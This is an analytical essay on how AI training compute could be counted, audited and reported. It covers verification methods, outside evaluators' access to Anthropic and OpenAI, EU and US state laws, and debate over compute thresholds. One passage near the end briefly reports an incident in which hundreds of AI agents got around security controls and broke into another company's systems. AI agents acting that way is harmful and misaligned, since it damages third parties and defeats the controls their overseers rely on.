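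The method works badly for developers who own their chips, since the cloud provider and the customer are then the same company. Close partnerships have a similar problem. Heim and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon, say both sides of such a deal have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly a register of sales and transfers of advanced chips. An auditor could use the register to compare the chips a company reports owning with those its suppliers report delivering, and would otherwise have to ask each supplier and visit the data centres.

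### Checking the training run itself

Researchers have proposed technical checks that would rely less on a developer's honesty. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes a system in which AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory for an inspector to retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights, and the authorities would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile large numbers of them. If a snapshot matched no declared run, the developer would have to explain it.

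Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) focuses on proving how a developer trained a particular model. The developer gives the verifier the training data in order, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier picks a few stretches of training, repeats each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Chips can round the same calculation slightly differently each time, so the verifier has to allow small differences. A model also does unusually well for a short time on data it has just seen, which helps the verifier test whether the data appeared when the developer says it did.

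Repeating part of a run is expensive but affordable. If the company in the invented project had saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints of the student, repeating 30 of the stretches between them would take 3% of the student's pretraining compute. That is about 126,000 GPU-hours, or $250,000 at $2 an hour.

A successful test would be good evidence that the declared run produced the model, but it would not show that the developer had declared every run, which is why Shavit's design needs snapshots from the chips. The student model would pass even if its developer had never mentioned the teacher, because its own training happened as described.

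These methods are not ready for routine use. Heim and colleagues point out that the method for verifying training data requires the developer to share sensitive data, and that its inventors left a fully private version to future work. One possible solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify facts about a job without revealing its code or data. Nvidia's H100 has one, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this use in working data centres, and research on auditing training this way was at an early stage.

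Progress since then seems to have been limited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in 2026 that no existing regulatory regime it covers could verify reported training compute by independent technical means. The basic method in Dean and Larsen's November 2026 design relies on workload logs. Audits will probably depend on people reading records for the next few years.

### Who should do the audit

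Companies pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Laws reduce this risk through rules on personal and financial ties, legal liability for bad audits, and inspections by a regulator. Outside evaluators of AI models have mostly had to set their own rules.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one way to arrange this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers compute costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. That screening is reasonable, but a company under audit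 should not be able to reject a reviewer for asking difficult questions.

Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would probably fail the independence test for accountants. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI lab staff. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

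Some of this is unfair to METR, since it disclosed the ties itself and accountants also take fees from the companies they audit. The point about authority is stronger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners. Bank examiners work for a government agency, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic aims to have a plan ready by 15 December 2026 for government support of embedded evaluators, including who pays them and how they stay independent.

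California has started to build a more formal system. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors that assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither description mentions compute, but SB 53's duties depend on a compute threshold, so checking a developer's total compute looks like a natural job for auditors on the AB 1405 register. The governor has ordered agencies to fast-track both laws, and a November report from his administration recommends making independent oversight mandatory.

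California will need more auditors as well as more rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that the state must strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Several people who worked on that report have since changed jobs, with one now at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they show why an audit scheme needs a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include such "cool off periods".

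Compute auditing may be easier to staff than safety evaluation. Much of it is comparing logs with bills and counting equipment, which accountants and data-centre engineers already know how to do. They would need help from AI researchers mainly with classification.

### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and have similar access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides for itself whether something falls into one of them.

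METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR saw between August and October, including internal training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR must have seen some information about compute, because it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for the speed-up. But it may not have seen job logs or chip inventories, and it was not auditing a total.

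Access to private figures can show how close a number is to a threshold. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures from the private version of the same report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it didn't show how close the factor was to 2. A developer who reports only that a model is below 10^25 operations could similarly leave readers unable to tell how close it is to that threshold.

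In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

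On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot safety program with four outside groups: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what the evaluators may see, which includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. He welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's pledge.

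The list contains no chip inventories, cloud bills or job logs. An evaluator might still be able to estimate the compute for one run. METR is due to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can examine the text the model generated during it. If OpenAI also disclosed the model's size, METR could estimate the compute used to generate that text, using the usual figure of two operations per parameter for each token. It would learn nothing about runs outside the agreed scope, so it could not tell whether OpenAI had reported everything.

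The publication terms would also make an accounting audit difficult. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as an unreleased teacher, which an auditor would need to mention. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses.

These groups can publicly describe the limits of their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. By early December, Apollo had used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

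As far as the published terms show, neither company has given an outside group the right to audit its compute. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest, because staff with access like that of the internal risk teams may well be able to see compute records. OpenAI's evaluators would have to ask for them. It would be unfair to call this a failing of the programmes, since the embedded evaluators are there to study how models behave. But a regulator should not assume that they are already checking the compute figures.

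### Trade secrets

Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The concern is genuine, because a rival could use leaked job logs to avoid repeating a company's failed experiments. Anthropic also told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and people who want AI development to slow down for safety reasons have reason to keep that information private too.

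An audit is still possible when its evidence is secret, though it is less persuasive. Readers of a financial audit don't see the evidence either, but they accept the auditor's opinion partly because investors can sue over a bad audit and a regulator can inspect the auditor's working papers. METR's readers have neither protection. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review. A government regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality should be able to inspect the working papers of a compute audit.

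A compute audit also needs to reveal less than a study of research methods. The published opinion could be a page long, giving the counted and excluded totals, the auditor's level of confidence and the largest unexplained gap. A rival couldn't learn how to train a better model from any of that, although a very precise total might help it guess the audited model's size. The auditor could round the total if it was far from a threshold.

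The amount of redaction has varied even within METR's work. METR said that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication. An auditor could not work on those terms, because a company near a threshold could influence how the auditor described its total.

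A reasonable rule would let a company redact its methods, model sizes and prices, but not the totals, the auditor's opinion or the list of requests it refused. Someone other than the company should settle disputes about what it may redact. If the company refused to show its chip inventory, the auditor should decline to give a clean opinion, as a financial auditor would if a client refused to show its bank statements.

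## What developers must report today, and what they publish

Neither the EU nor California requires developers to itemise their training compute or give written reasons for what they leave out. The EU comes closer, because its officials can obtain a compute total and an explanation of how it was calculated. California's law depends on a count of training compute that developers don't have to show anyone. The public relies mostly on outside estimates and what companies choose to disclose.

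### The European Union

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including a compute total, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The European Commission explains that models released under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from this duty, unless they have systemic risk. The company in the invented project could therefore release its student model openly, keep the total at 8 × 10^24, and not have to give anyone a compute figure.

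A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must also notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the notification to include the information needed to show that the model has met the threshold, but no one has to show that a model has not met it.

These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently missing a notification, ignoring a request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine on that year's figures would be about $135 million, close to the cost of a 10^26 training run.

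A developer that documents its method has some protection, since an honest estimate that later proves wrong is not necessarily negligent. The weak point is detecting violations. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, reports that in its first requests, on 24 August, the AI Office assumed that developers had already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, which cover model evaluations, incidents and cybersecurity.

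The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The office may be most likely to learn of an undeclared teacher model from an engineer who reports it through the whistleblower tool.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. None of these documents has to contain a compute or cost figure, although the California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is required.

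The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report required information, or that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law does not ask for a compute total, so it has no specific penalty for a false one. A developer that wrongly calculated its total as below 10^26 operations would break the law by not meeting the obligations of covered developers. To prove the violation, the attorney general would have to reconstruct the total without a reported figure to work from.

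The public would see little of what the state receives, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have given outsiders more information. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold.

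The Carnegie report on SB 53 (Ziosi et al.) describes the law's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government gains the power to check their claims. This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology. But which companies the law covers depends on compute, and the state has to trust what companies say about their compute because it cannot verify it.

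New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This was a simple way to address the distillation loophole, because a regulator would only need to identify the teacher model, not add its compute to the student's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

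The amended act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

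Illinois has followed with a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, groups the duties in all three states under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Accounting for compute is not among these duties. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument works for safety practices, but a fixed compute threshold is itself a detailed rule and can also go out of date.

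| | European Union | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | General-purpose model; further duties above 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Compute figure owed | One total, with the method | None | None |
| Cost figure owed | None | None | None |
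| Who receives the compute figure | AI Office; national authorities on request | Nobody | Nobody |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Itemised account | No | No | No |
| Reasons for each exclusion | No | No | No |

### The federal rule that never took effect

The United States came close to adopting a national reporting requirement in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that companies tell it every quarter if they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Those companies would then have had to answer questions about security, who held the model's weights and the results of red-teaming.

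The proposal also covered large computing clusters, whether or not their owners were training a model. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, combined with very fast networking. That is about 101,000 H100s at the peak speed used earlier. The department could have compared the reports on clusters with those on training runs, as an auditor must to find unreported computing work.

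The department was acting on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. The proposed rule would not have required an itemised account either, but no federal rule since then has required even the basic notification.

### Proposals for 2027

The Governor of California published recommendations on 18 November 2026 for strengthening SB 53. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit how AI is used to design its successors. As outlined, the recommendations call for more transparency about automated research but do not mention a standard account of training compute.

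AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on the same day as SB 27, would put several of these ideas into law. It would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the bill and expects its technical problems to be fixed.

California's threshold would then match the EU's 10^25, but the two might still count compute differently. Suppose Developer A and Developer B each train a model with a tenth as much compute as before. Unless AB 1 settles whether to count synthetic data, A could report 9 × 10^24, just below the new threshold, and B could report 1.1 × 10^25, just above it.

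The bill would also change who counts as a large developer. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the strongest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold, so it can miss a company that spends heavily before it earns much. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than $100 million on research computing alone in part of 2025, and would exceed the new threshold if that spending counted as frontier research and California's law applied to them. But a spending test needs accounting rules too, particularly for staff pay and the cost of chips a company owns.

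AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, where neither the AI Office nor Cal OES has staff. This could matter more for compute accounting than the new threshold. If the evaluators' duties included checking the compute count, they could compare job logs with chip inventories, as an auditor would. Cal OES could also issue emergency orders to disclose information about a safety incident. Developers would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

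A bipartisan draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. The next Congress, which could take it up, begins on 3 January, Newsweek reports. If the override passed without a federal reporting duty to replace the state ones, the only compute figures required by any of these laws would go to the EU.

### What companies publish voluntarily

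*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their most important models. Nine of the indicators concern compute, including hardware, energy use and how the company allocates its computing. The average score was about 41 out of 100. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data and what happens after release.

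The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall overstates how much companies cut back their disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the team made several indicators stricter. The 2025 edition also scored some companies for the first time. Six of the 13 companies did not supply a report, so the team gathered the information itself.

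Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed using 6 × 10^23 FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A year later it disclosed neither figure, although it was still one of the three highest-scoring companies.

Several companies first published their compute in 2024 because they were asked to submit reports for the Index. Asking can therefore work, but companies that disclose voluntarily can stop. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index scored in the middle group, which Wan and colleagues attribute to companies wanting to avoid a very low rank but gaining little from a high one.

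The EU's Code of Practice hasn't obviously helped the public either. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. This is unsurprising, because under the Code, compute figures go to regulators and each company decides whether to publish them.

On 7 December 2026, three researchers at Our World in Data, a nonprofit that publishes statistics on global problems, called on AI companies to publish how much compute they use to train their models. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) argues that outsiders need the figures to tell whether AI is improving because of more compute or better methods. Compute depends on chip factories, power plants and data centres, which take years to build. Better methods don't have these limits, so governments would have less time to react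 if methods were driving most of the progress.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) adds that companies could release the numbers the same day, since they already need them for regulators. None of the leading models on her timeline has a figure from its developer, and almost all of those from the past year lack even a rough estimate.

Estimates of training compute are weak evidence about any one model. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reported on 2 December that about half of 1,102 notable models had no figure. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bachler warns that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. If this estimate were off by up to a factor of 30 in either direction, the true total could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, and the lower end is below California's threshold.

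A single published number per model would be a large improvement on that, but readers could easily misread it unless companies said what they had counted. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, which leaves out the compute used for the teacher model and the discarded runs. A company that counted more than its rivals would look less efficient because it had disclosed more. Companies could avoid most of this problem by also publishing the total they excluded, as in the public summary of the specimen report.

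### Anthropic's claim about Claude

Three days before that appeal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report of his post, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some had taken much less. He acknowledged that saying so would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

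If he is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would not need a transparency report under SB 53, though the company may still be a frontier developer because of its largest models.

The claim is useful, but outsiders can't test it. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no counting method. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a later clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That settles one of the larger uncertainties. An accounting report that let an outsider test the rest would need to show:

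- every Claude model released in 2026, with a rule for when an updated version counts as a separate model
- a total for each, with its margin of error
- the compute behind any earlier weights that a model started from
- the compute used to generate synthetic data and to train and run any teacher model
- the discarded runs, listed separately
- chip-hours, chip types, number formats and utilisation, with logs that an independent person could inspect

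Counting a teacher model's compute toward its students' totals could change whether most of a company's models are below 10^26 operations. Suppose a company releases five models in a year. It trains the largest with 3 × 10^26 operations and distils the other four from it, using 5 × 10^25 each. By the EU's count, four of the five are below 10^26. If each student's total includes the teacher's compute, the four students are at 3.5 × 10^26 each, and none of the five models is below 10^26.

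Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this describes Claude. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's largest models being above 10^26, and that one of the smaller models might be partly distilled from a larger one. He presents both as guesses.

The reply shows how number formats can mislead outsiders as well. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for some of these models, assuming that Anthropic trained them with 8-bit arithmetic. He now suspects 16-bit arithmetic and about half as many chips. An H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an estimate based on chip-hours will be off by a factor of two if it assumes the wrong format. Under SB 53, an operation counts the same in either format.

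A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. That is about 1.6% of the $8.945 billion that Anthropic reported for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so even several such runs would leave most of the money for serving customers, research and other uses. This rough comparison does not contradict McCandlish, but it shows how much of a company's computing a statement about individual models can leave out.

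Anthropic had some reason to want to look efficient, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But McCandlish used the claim to argue for a lower threshold that he thinks would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not have made that argument.

### Compute as a weakening guide

McCandlish mainly argues that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, models could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but he wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

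Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can improve a model with better data, distillation or more computing when the model is used. Scaling laws are also better at forecasting how well a model predicts text than which abilities it will have.

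Much of what has happened since supports her view. Reasoning training raised scores sharply for little extra compute, and a leading developer now says it advanced the frontier with models below California's threshold. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got around security controls and broke into another company's systems. McCandlish also argues that the threshold had kept this incident outside regulation, but that is hard to confirm. Bauer-Kahan says only that it is unclear whether the incident met SB 53's test for reporting, which also depends on what harm occurred.

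Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, which can catch many harmless models provided that few dangerous ones fall below the line. Hooker's objections are weaker against this use, though they would be close to decisive if a regulator used compute to rank models by danger. McCandlish's statement is evidence that a threshold of 10^26 is now too high to meet Heim and Koessler's condition. He still supports a compute threshold, but wants it lower and combined with other measures.

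The Commission uses training compute to decide which models are general-purpose, but it calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model, while an unusually capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be one. The Commission prefers compute for now partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. It has said it may use benchmarks in future.

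In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and proposed that developers use it to set common limits. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Unlike a compute total, loss reflects better algorithms, because it measures the result of training.

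However, Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Companies' pretraining losses are also hard to compare unless they are measured on the same text. Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026), an AFP report, notes that the two companies disagree about the unit and the level at which to slow down. Unlike compute, loss is unknown until the developer has trained the model.

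If most recent progress comes from algorithms, outsiders have more reason to want compute totals. They can't tell from a falling loss curve whether a company improved its methods or just used more chips. If they knew the compute used for each point on the curve, they could tell the difference and check McCandlish's argument for themselves.

### Updating the thresholds

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that compute thresholds need regular revision, but there are reasons both to raise and to lower them. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 19 months, so a law meant to cover only the frontier has to raise its threshold. But better methods reach the same ability with less compute, so a law meant to cover a fixed level of ability has to lower its threshold.

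Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 do the work of about three times as much compute. A model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations would then need about 10^26. If methods kept improving threefold every year, a threshold tied to that level of ability would have to fall tenfold in about 25 months:

threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ 3^t

Anthropic has recommended since June that the compute threshold for large developers fall from 10^26 to 10^25. At this rate, that would make up for about two years of progress. The EU is under pressure to reconsider its 10^25 threshold because so many models will exceed it. Both positions can be right because the two laws differ in whom they cover. The EU law applies heavy duties to any developer above its threshold, so a low threshold covers small companies. AB 1 would reserve its strongest duties for companies that also spend more than $100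 million a year, which makes a low compute threshold easier to accept.

Lowering the threshold has a limit, because each reduction brings more developers under the rules, and at some point checking them all would cost more than a regulator could afford. backslashN calls Anthropic's figures bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov thinks this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities turn out to need.

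Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep thresholds current. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency replace the compute thresholds from 2027. It would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation each year. That is normal in tax law but a mistake here, because the dollar threshold would have risen while the cost of the same training run fell. Heim and Koessler's estimate implies that the price of a given amount of computation falls by about 29% a year.

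An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer to keep pace with technology, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. Lawmakers later removed that power. The state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a law to make them. This protects companies from sudden rule changes, but a threshold can become much less useful in the year or so it takes to pass a bill.

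Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Developers plan large runs months ahead, and the law should not change halfway through a run. To avoid this, a regulator could announce a new threshold once a year and apply it only to runs that start after the announcement. The regulator will also face lobbying each time it changes the threshold.

The European Commission's draft guidelines proposed a compute threshold for general-purpose models below 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its examples came from academic and nonprofit groups whose models should not have been in the sample. To choose a new systemic-risk threshold well, it would need test scores and training compute for many models above and below the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with compute counted the same way for each. The AI Office can ask developers for their compute totals,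 including for most models below 10^25 FLOP. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations in January 2027, but SB 53 gives it no right to see those totals.
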